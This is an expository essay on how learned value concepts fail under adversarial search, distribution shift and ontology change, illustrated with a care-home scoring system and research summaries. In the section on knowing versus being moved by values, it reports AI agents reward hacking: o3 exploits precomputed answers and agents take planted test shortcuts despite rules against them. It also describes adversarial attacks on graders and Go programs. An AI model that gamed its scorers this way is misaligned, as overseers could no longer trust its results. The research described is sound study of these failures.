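# Adversarial, distributional and ontological brittleness of learned values

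## What a learned value concept is and what it means for it to break

A value concept is a learned function that scores situations, outcomes or plans by how good they are, or by some property that people value, such as honesty or health. Engineers rarely write such a function by hand, since nobody can list everything that makes an outcome good. They train it on examples that people have judged, then use it to score cases that no person has judged. It can fail on these new cases in three ways. A person or program may search for inputs that it scores wrongly. The situations it scores may come to differ from its training examples. Or the system that contains it may start to represent the world in new terms, until the old concept no longer refers to anything definite.

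Explaining that last failure requires two more ideas. A world model is a system's internal description of its environment, which it uses to predict what will happen. An ontology is the set of entities, properties and relations that a world model uses to describe the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces, squares and legal moves, while a weather model's contains temperature, pressure and humidity at the points of a grid. Every value concept takes inputs described in some ontology. For example, a function that scores chess positions cannot score a photograph of a chessboard until another program has converted the photograph into pieces and squares.

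### A care home and three uses of one score

Suppose that a care home installs an AI system to keep track of how its eighty residents are doing. Each resident has one record per day, listing hours slept, meals eaten, weight, distance walked, visitors, presses of the call button, a pain rating, whether the day went according to the resident's wishes, and a short note from the nurse. Nurses who know the residents read 5,000 old records and mark those in which the resident was doing well. The AI uses these labels to learn a function V that gives any record x a score V(x) between 0 and 1. V is its value concept for "this resident is doing well".

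The home can use V only to judge cases. Every morning the AI scores the previous day's records and lists the residents with low scores for a nurse to visit. A mistake results in one needless or missed visit, and the nurse has a fair chance of noticing it.

Engineers can also use V to train another system. Suppose a second program draws up the staff rota and the menus, and engineers repeatedly adjust it so that the records resulting from its choices score higher. V is then a reward model, a learned scorer of outputs whose scores are used to train or select another system's behavior. Its mistakes matter more in this role because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the higher score is deserved.

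Finally, V can be the target of a search over plans. The AI generates ten thousand possible care plans for the coming week. For each plan p, its world model predicts the record M(p) that would result, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest V(M(p)). These records are predictions, so no nurse has seen any of them. The chosen plan may score highest because it is good, because V overrates its predicted record, or because the world model's prediction is too optimistic.

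The first two uses already occur together in work on language models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes using one model as a judge to read transcripts from another, OpenAI's o3, and flag suspected cheating. Many flags were false alarms, so people reviewed them by hand, and the arrangement worked as a filter. The obvious next step is to train o3 against the judge's verdicts, but METR warns that this would also reward any cheating subtle enough for the judge to miss. The same errors are therefore tolerable when the judge filters transcripts for human review but possibly dangerous when its verdicts are used for training.

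In the care home the three failures look like this:

- Adversarial brittleness is failure on inputs found by searching for failures, however rare they are otherwise: a manager whose bonus depends on the score tries one wording of the nurse's note after another until a resident with bedsores scores 0.97.
- Distributional brittleness is failure on ordinary inputs because their mix differs from that of training, with nobody searching for errors: the home opens a ward for people recovering from hip surgery, who sleep badly and hardly walk while healing perfectly well, and V scores them as doing poorly.
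- Ontological brittleness is failure because the terms in which the value concept is stated change or split when the system revises its world model: a better model of dementia separates what a resident wanted before the illness from what she asks for today, the old record had a single entry for "wishes", and V has no defined answer when the two conflict.

### The dispute over whether value is fragile

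People who write about AI risk have argued since 2009 over whether "value is fragile", and much of the argument has been between people who had different failures in mind.

The phrase "value is fragile" comes from a 2009 essay of that title by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Value is Fragile* argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. If it lacked only the idea that feelings should be about something real, it might feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. If it lacked only the value of conscious experience, it might make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission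 would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be.

Complexity and fragility are different properties. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky uses "complexity" to mean the amount of information an AI's preferences would have to contain for it to act acceptably without further human advice. A telephone directory is complex but hardly fragile, since a wrong digit affects only one entry, while a short password fails if any character is wrong. So even if human values take a great deal of information to write down, a small error in them isn't necessarily ruinous.

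*An even deeper atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, reconstructs the argument for how a small error in learned values could become ruinous. A slightly wrong scoring function agrees with the right one across the options people normally consider, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the option that the wrong function scores highest is, by the right standard, no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to anybody. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down, and most of the later disagreement is about those questions.

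Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted that learned values would err in the way Yudkowsky's examples suggest. In those examples, a person writes out a definition and forgets a line. Forgetting to include consciousness is like describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils, and a network trained on many photographs of faces doesn't make that sort of mistake. (Whether the image it scores as most face-like would still look like a face is a separate question about search.) By the same reasoning, V is unlikely to leave out pain altogether, because its 5,000 labels came from nurses who care about pain, and is more likely to weigh pain slightly wrongly. Grace also questioned whether errors would become permanent before people could correct them.

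This argument seems right, but it shows only that the omission examples are a poor guide to what training produces, not that the errors training does produce are harmless. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, made this objection. "A little wrong" presupposes a measure of distance, and nobody has supplied one. Two situations that people find nearly identical may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and two that people find very different may be close together. Value might be robust to changes that look small to people but fragile to changes that are small in the network's representation.

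Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning such measures, given its success with images. Wentworth replied that networks learn measures that help them predict, which need not match the ones people use, and that nobody could check whether they matched. By the end, Shah was forecasting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted to know what anyone could verify beforehand.

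Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, then argued that the debate had left out the dynamics, meaning everything that happens between a goal and its outcome. Turner defines fragility as how much the value of the final outcome changes, under given dynamics, when you perturb the goals of the system steering toward it. A relentless maximizer and a milder optimizer with the same flawed values can produce very different outcomes.

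A small piece of mathematics, which Turner mentions in passing, shows how the distance measure and the dynamics both enter. Let U(p) be the true worth of a plan and V(p), for short, the score it gets. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any plan. Let p be the plan with the highest score and q the plan that is truly best. Then

U(p) ≥ V(p) − ε ≥ V(q) − ε ≥ U(q) − 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because p has the highest score. Choosing by V therefore loses at most 2ε, however hard we search, so value is not fragile if distance means the largest error anywhere.

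But training at best makes the average error small, without limiting the largest one. Suppose V scores a million care plans and is exactly right on all but one, which keeps the resident sedated all week. That plan is worth 0.1, but V gives it 1.0, more than any other plan. The average error is below one in a million, so someone who uses V to judge plans drawn at random will practically never see the mistake. A planner that picks the highest score will choose sedation every time. A quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring share of options, here the top one percent, will choose it on average once in ten thousand draws. The limit from the proof still holds, but ε is now 0.9, so it only guarantees a loss of no more than 1.8, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

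Wentworth wanted to keep the dynamics out of the definition so that one answer about fragility could apply to many scenarios. The two nearly agreed on a common form of the question: if U is replaced by a slightly different function and the choice is restricted to reachable outcomes, is the best outcome by the altered function still nearly the best by U? Wentworth added a toy model in which a small displacement from the best outcome causes a loss of roughly ½(k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + …), where each d is the distance moved in some direction and each k measures how steeply worth falls off in that direction. For a care-home resident, k is tiny for the color of the walls and very large for the dose of a painkiller. If the AI can only choose paint, a flawed V does little harm. Wentworth conceded that the model has many problems. It also covers only small displacements, whereas Yudkowsky's worry was always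 about large ones.

The dispute continued in late 2025, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems will end up with alien motives and that this will be fatal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals, optimized extremely hard, lead to a world of roughly no value, but he disputes that AI systems have to optimize long-term goals that hard. Image classifiers misclassify specially altered pictures that would fool no human, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training. On this view, an AI that follows instructions and refuses dangerous actions might similarly get by with imperfect concepts.

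Yudkowsky and Grace can therefore both be right. Yudkowsky was describing values that have lost a whole component and that a very powerful optimizer then pursues to the limit, while Grace was describing the ordinary errors of training in a world that can still respond to them. The claim that a value concept is brittle is vague unless it specifies what is perturbed, how the perturbation is chosen, and how the concept is used. The perturbation may change a single record, the mix of records, the vocabulary of the records, or V itself. A search may select it, or it may result from a flu season or an upgrade to the world model. The same V may be used to produce a morning list for nurses or to pick one plan out of a million.

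### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

A system can also fail people even though it knows their values very well. Here "knowing" a value means being able to apply it correctly when asked, and being "moved" by it means that it affects which action the system takes. Older examples of AI systems exploiting their scoring rules mostly involved programs that didn't know what their designers wanted, but newer systems can know this and exploit the rules anyway. On one task METR asked o3 to write a fast program, and o3 proposed code that looked up the answer the scoring software had already computed. When asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. Its knowledge was uneven, though, because on some other tasks it judged its exploits to be what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

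Newer models behave similarly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible test score but fails on hidden data. Judge models classed 57.1% of all runs as cheating. Six of the seven agents showed signs of having recognized the problem in the large majority of their runs that both judges classed this way. The basic instructions asked only for a high score, so an agent taking the shortcut was arguably doing as it was told. The runs with an explicit rule against such shortcuts are better evidence. Their cheating rate was 54.0%, only 6.2 percentage points lower than without the rule, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4.

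The gap appears with moral values too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built multiple-choice questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Four models averaged 88.7% accuracy when asked to pick the action that expresses a named value, such as security or benevolence. But across ten models, the values they endorsed on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind the actions they chose when no value was named. The correlation for human participants was 0.41, so people show the gap too. Both the questionnaire and the action choices are also answers to questions rather than conduct. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares stated values with the dialogue that models then write, across 4,941 scenarios, and finds that the mismatch persists even when the models reason explicitly first. Checking and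 rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

Knowledge may still make the right motivation easier to instill. Carlsmith points out that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, before developers train them to behave in any particular way. That later training can at least build on these concepts, whereas evolution could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because for nearly all of history no human had the concept.

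In the care home, a language model might correctly explain why a sedated resident is not doing well. But if the planner ranks its plans by V, and the explanation does not affect V, the resident still gets the sedative. To find the problem, the home would have to test V on those plans, because questioning the language model would not reveal it.

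## Inputs found by search: adversarial brittleness

The care-home manager who rewords a nurse's note until a resident with bedsores scores 0.97 is searching for V's mistakes. Ordinary training gives little protection against this, because it minimizes an average, which can be tiny despite one large error, as with the sedation plan. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on an input x whose correct label is y. Standard training looks for the θ that minimizes

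E[L(θ, x, y)],

where E is the average over examples drawn from the training distribution.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimizing a different quantity, with a worst case inside the average:

E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here S is the set of changes an adversary may make, such as shifting the brightness of each pixel by a few percent. The adversary picks the most damaging change in S for each example, and E averages the resulting losses. A model is adversarially brittle, relative to S, when the first quantity is small and the second is large.

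The definition keeps the label y fixed, so it assumes that no change in S alters the right answer. This is reasonable for slight pixel changes to a photograph of a cat, but it fails when S allows changes that are too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which would fool any classifier. In the care home, rewording a note leaves the resident's condition the same, but changing her pain rating from 2 to 8 describes someone in a worse state. A sensible S for V would include the first change and exclude the second, so choosing S requires already knowing something about what "doing well" means.

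### Small changes that add up

Suppose V is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, and an adversary can move every feature up or down by 0.1. Moving one feature changes the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is too little to notice. If the adversary moves every feature in the direction that raises the score, the changes add up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0, the full width of the 0-to-1 scale.

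If a coin toss picks each direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Even a shift of 0.2 would come up less than once in a billion tries, and the full 1.0 would require a thousand heads in a row. With n features, the searched shift is √n times the typical random one. That ratio is about 32 for 1,000 features and about 390 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers.

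An error can be both very rare and very easy to find because the adversary doesn't have to try combinations blindly. In the linear case, the sign of each weight shows which way to change that feature. In a neural network, an attacker can use the same calculus engineers use to adjust the parameters to find how the loss responds to every pixel in a single computation.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing exactly how a network's output changes along the line from an image to its adversarial version. That line crossed many separate linear pieces, significantly more than a line in a random direction did, so the explanation isn't literally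 true of deep networks. But a network doesn't need to be linear for many small, coordinated changes to have an effect that changes of the same size in random directions can't.

### Rare errors that lie close to everything

High dimension has another effect, which holds however the model computes its answer. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, first circulated as "Adversarial Spheres"), using a task simple enough to analyze exactly. The model receives a point in 500-dimensional space and has to tell whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors while staying on the surface of the sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. They found errors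 at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The squares of a point's coordinates on the inner sphere must sum to 1, so with n dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever equator you choose. Suppose a model gets 1% of the sphere wrong and these errors form a single round cap, the shape that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. To contain 1% of the surface, the cap has to start only 2.33/√n, or about 0.10, above the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from an error.

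In general, Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where p is the model's accuracy and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (2.33 for an accuracy of 99%). Better accuracy buys distance very slowly. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million moves the errors from about 0.10 away to about 0.21. The networks that the team trained came close to this limit. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result: in high dimension, almost every point on a sphere is a short step from any set that isn't too small, whatever its shape.

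A simpler network let the team see where the errors came from. It places a point on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are learned. The network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most of them did not (325 of the 500 by one count in the paper, 394 by another), yet the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. For a random point each z² is around 1/500, so the sum comes out near the average of the α's, and coefficients that are too large make up for others that are too small. A search can put the whole length of the point on one axis whose α exceeds 1, and then nothing compensates. V could be wrong in the same way if it gave too much weight to visitors and too little to meals, since the two errors would roughly cancel for most residents.

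With 50 million examples instead of one million, all 500 coefficients came out right. But when the team started from a flawless network, further training lowered the average loss and raised the worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps they could find errors again.

The theorem applies only to models that make some mistakes, so it doesn't make adversarial examples unavoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres. The classifier works because two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther from each other. Real photographs also aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, judges that this geometry is probably not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in practice.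 Still, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested many networks on real images of many sizes and consistently found adversarial examples easier to construct as the number of dimensions grew. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

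Gilmer's account treats adversarial examples as mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them come from something the model has learned correctly. Take a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

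E[min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ)]

is positive too, so that it still tends to agree after an adversary has done its worst. A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Suppose that nurses write longer notes about residents who are ill. Note length would then help V predict who is doing well, and V would have every reason to use it, but the manager could shorten a note without making anybody healthier.

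To test whether image classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen new class, then labeled it with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled "cat", which would look wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Since the visible content of the pictures had almost no connection with the labels, the new network must have learned mainly from the imperceptible alterations, and what it learned also applied to real photographs.

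A little visible information might have leaked into the random labels, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment addresses this objection by giving all pictures from each class the same wrong label, so that anything learned from visible shapes would lower the test score. The new network still scored 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the features used by a network already hardened against attack. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. Their account also explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools separately trained networks, since they all learn the same non-robust patterns from similar data.

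This doesn't rule out Gilmer's kind of error. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge adversarial examples that use no predictive feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of learned weights. The distinction probably matters for repair. More training data should shrink blind spots, as it did in the spheres task, but it wouldn't train a model to stop using a pattern that predicts the label.

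Newer accounts attribute adversarial examples to how networks represent features internally. Neural networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in the space of their internal activity, which researchers call superposition. Because the directions overlap, changing one feature slightly changes others, so an attacker can move a target feature by pushing on many unrelated ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition would also explain why the alterations look like noise, since the features under attack have only the overlap in common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied the amount of overlap in small controlled networks and concluded that superposition is sufficient for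 vulnerability but not necessary.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as cats. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat, and repeated this many times to map the set. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the set extended in about 3,060 independent directions. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Most images in the network's set look like static to a person. With CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the set for a meaningless string of letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

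If a concept extends in nearly every direction, any image must be close to it. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the concept falls from about 500 to about 50 as the concept grows from a few dimensions to all of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had concepts with fewer dimensions. This is only a correlation, and the measurement may produce part of it. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as it reaches the concept, so when the concept is close, the samples stay almost as scattered as the starting noise. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to believe that an ordinary network's concept of "cat" is the human one with a few errors near its boundary.

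### Training on the worst cases

Adversarial training tries to minimize the worst-case loss directly. In the version that Mądry and colleagues developed, each round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its permitted set.
2. Compute how the network's loss responds to every pixel, and move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
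3. If an image has left the permitted set, return it to the nearest point inside. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments).
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

The next round attacks the updated network, so the attacks adapt as the network changes. Danskin's theorem justifies the update by showing that, under certain conditions, adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the worst input also reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't strictly meet these conditions, and the search finds only approximately worst inputs, but in practice the loss fell steadily.

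The strength of the search and the size of the network both made a large difference. When the attack used in training took one big step instead of several small ones, the network learned to handle those particular alterations but, when larger changes were permitted, had no defense against the full search. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task well from unaltered images. Separating whole neighborhoods of images requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the images themselves.

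On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. An ordinary network can score 95% on clean images and 0% under such attacks. The hardened network of 2017 scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the strongest attack the team tried. A 2023 network included in the 2026 comparison by Salvatore and colleagues scores 71.07% under attacks with the same limit. All scores under attack are upper bounds, because a better search might find errors that existing ones miss.

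Hardened networks also seem to rely more on what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and hardened networks to design small alterations to photographs of animals. They showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine categories it belonged to. The alterations were much smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs, and random changes of the same size have no effect on people. Alterations designed to fool the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. When the alterations were designed to fool a hardened network, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When these alterations were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

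So an attack on these hardened networks had to change something that people also use. The match was only partial, since people needed changes about twice as strong as the networks did for the same effect. The fixed-label assumption also failed at a size of change where it was expected to hold. If most viewers now see a cat, a network that labels the image a cat may not have made an error, which bears on whether adversarial brittleness is a separate kind of failure.

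### Would more capacity and data remove the errors?

In 2018 the alignment researchers Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about where this work would lead. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent, the standard training method, to be full of "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the function doesn't do what its designers intended. He thought that no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them, and that no competitive training method would be free of them by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most images correctly, but that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both.

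Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* revisited the exchange and leaned cautiously toward Christiano, mainly because of the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. Davis reasoned that if attacks on a hardened network also fool people, the network's concept must have moved closer to the human one. A commenter replied that adversarial training only treats symptoms, by teaching a network to rely less on certain features.

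The results on images support Christiano about the direction. Larger networks do better under adversarial training, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% to at least 71%. But "enough" capacity and data is still a long way off, even for tiny photographs in ten classes and one narrow set of permitted changes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that adversarial training in small regions around the data points uses samples inefficiently, which suggests that it could require a very large amount of data. Salvatore and colleagues found that the concepts of the most robust networks still extend in about 250 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Only the few concepts with the fewest dimensions yielded images that a person could recognize.

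Go is a better test of whether great skill removes the errors. A Go program judges how good a board position is, much as V judges a resident's day, and chooses moves by searching over what might follow. The strongest programs play far better than any human. An attacker can make only legal moves, and nobody disputes who has won. Go is also adversarial, so one might expect training for ordinary strength to produce robustness as well.

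*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Yet these adversaries lose to human amateurs. Their most effective method leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it wrongly evaluates as safe until the adversary captures it. Human experts can use the same method to beat several superhuman programs.

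*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already adopted one of them, adding positions with such rings to the training games. The updated program defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further until it won again. One of the further-trained versions won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which was examining 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times what superhuman play requires. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

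For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine rounds of attack and defense. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. This adversary also used a ring. The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original design was at fault, but ring attacks beat that program as well.

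The defenses made the programs harder to beat when they searched deeply, and training reliably blocked the particular attacks it covered. But the programs had to learn each variation of the ring almost separately. Human players see the variants as nearly the same, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation. Despite their superhuman skill and a large supply of examples, the programs did not learn the simple concept that would have covered every case.

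On present evidence, Yudkowsky's forecast about timing has held up better than the claim that more computing power cannot solve the problem. AI systems have become extremely capable but still make exploitable errors, even in narrow domains. Yet robustness has kept improving with better training and larger networks, and no experiment has shown a limit that further scale could not overcome. Christiano's prediction is harder to test, because any failure can be attributed to too little capacity or data.

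Tseng and colleagues list language models, along with Go programs and image classifiers, among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs. The problem is harder to define for text, because changing one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it, so there is no obvious counterpart to a small change in every pixel. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that for any given next word, exponentially many nonsense strings would lead a model to predict it confidently. In earlier work, Ganguli and Atsushi Yamamura used such strings to make language models that grade answers award better grades. Such a grader is a learned value concept, and a system rewarded for high scores during training can search for inputs that the grader overrates, even if no hostile person is involved.

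## Ordinary changes in the situations met: distributional brittleness

When the care home opens its ward for people recovering from hip surgery, V starts misjudging residents on the first morning, although nobody is searching for its mistakes.

Defining this failure takes two averages. Write E_train for the average over the situations that supplied the training examples, and E_use for the average over the situations in which people now use the model. A value concept is distributionally brittle, relative to this pair, when

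E_train[L(θ, x, y)] is small and E_use[L(θ, x, y)] is large.

Neither side contains a maximum, so the inputs that cause problems are typical of the new situation, and no adversary has to select them. Some researchers, though, treat adversarial examples as the worst case of a changed distribution.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, count any difference in P(x, y) between training and use as distribution shift. Here P(x, y) is how often the input x occurs together with the correct label y. It is a product,

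P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

of how often x occurs and how often y is the right label when it does. A shift can therefore change which inputs V meets, what a given input indicates about the truth, or both.

### New inputs, and old inputs with new meanings

An outbreak of winter flu mostly changes P(x). Records showing almost no sleep or food become common, but the right answer for each record stays the same. Suppose such records made up 1% of the training set (50 out of 5,000) and V learned them poorly, so it misjudges 30% of them and 1% of all others. Its overall error rate in training is then about 1.3%. If they make up a fifth of records during an outbreak, the rate rises to 6.8%, even though V hasn't changed.

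Liu and colleagues call this individual selection bias, while much of the field calls it covariate shift. In principle the home can correct for it without new labels, by weighting each old record by the frequency of its kind in the outbreak divided by that kind's frequency in training. The weight is 20 for the rare kind and about 0.8 for the rest, and the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of V's error during the outbreak. But just 50 records carry a fifth of the total weight, and reweighting cannot correct for a kind of record that never occurred in training.

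The hip ward changes P(y | x). Suppose V relies on whether a resident walked at least fifty meters the day before. In the training records this cue matches wellbeing in 98% of cases, because residents who stayed in their chairs were nearly always ill or miserable. Among the surgical patients it matches in only 60%, so V's accuracy on them is also 60%. If they make up 20 of the home's 80 residents, the number of wrong scores on an average morning rises from 1.6 to 9.2. Accuracy across the whole home is still 88.5%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would not notice that V does little better than chance on the hip ward.

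V had learned the old residents' pattern correctly, so neither more of their records nor a more accurate learner would help. Suppose the records also support a sounder judgment, based on pain, appetite and the nurse's note, that is right in 96% of cases in both groups. It makes 200 mistakes on the training records and the walking cue makes 100, so training favors the walking cue. Combining the two doesn't solve the problem either. If their errors are independent, the walking cue is right in 67% of the training cases where they disagree, and a learner that relies on the evidence will follow the walking cue in those cases. In the surgical ward, the walking cue is right in only 6% of the disagreements.

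Liu and colleagues call an association like this one, which isn't causal and changes between training and use, a spurious correlation. Whether P(y | x) changes also depends on what the record contains. If the home adds a field for recent surgery, "hardly walked, new hip last week" becomes a new input with a stable meaning, and labeled examples can teach V the right answer. Without the field, a healing patient and a neglected one could have identical records.

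### Many concepts fit the same data

Often the right rule and a wrong one fit the training data equally well, a problem known as underspecification. Suppose three yes-or-no cues (walking, appetite and freedom from pain) always agree in the training records. V's training then covers only two of the eight possible combinations. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a verdict to all eight, and 2⁶ = 64 of them fit every training record perfectly. These 64 rules differ only on residents whose cues disagree, such as the woman who eats well and feels no pain but can't walk. Another million records of the same sort wouldn't rule out any of the 64, and the choice among them would depend on the network's design and on chance details of training.

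Those accidents can greatly affect how a model handles unfamiliar sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same training sentences each time and varied only the random elements of the process. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on test sentences like those in training. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored anywhere from 0% to 66%, a spread that nobody could have predicted from the ordinary test scores.

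Underspecification also affects the values of recent models, which are larger than BERT. Developers usually instill these values by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different Model Specs, which are developers' descriptions of how a model should behave. The models could then end up with different values even after identical alignment fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values, and the earlier documents determined which set a model learned.

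### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

When the learner is an agent, underspecification can produce goal misgeneralization, in which the agent competently pursues a goal in new situations that coincided with the intended one only in training. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it ran to the right-hand end and often passed the coin on the way. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this much rarer.

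In a second game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use.

The reward was correct in both games. Rohin Shah and colleagues stressed this point in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and added several more cases. One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When given a partner that visited them in the wrong order, it followed that one too and was penalized repeatedly. They also showed the language model Gopher examples in which an assistant asks the user for the unknown values in an arithmetic problem. When a problem had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question.

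In CoinRun, skill survives a change that the goal does not because training tests skill much more thoroughly. Training penalizes mistimed jumps on every level but never penalizes indifference to the coin. The levels also vary too much for a memorized sequence of moves to work. Because the skills are useful for either goal, the agent learns to jump whichever goal it picks up.

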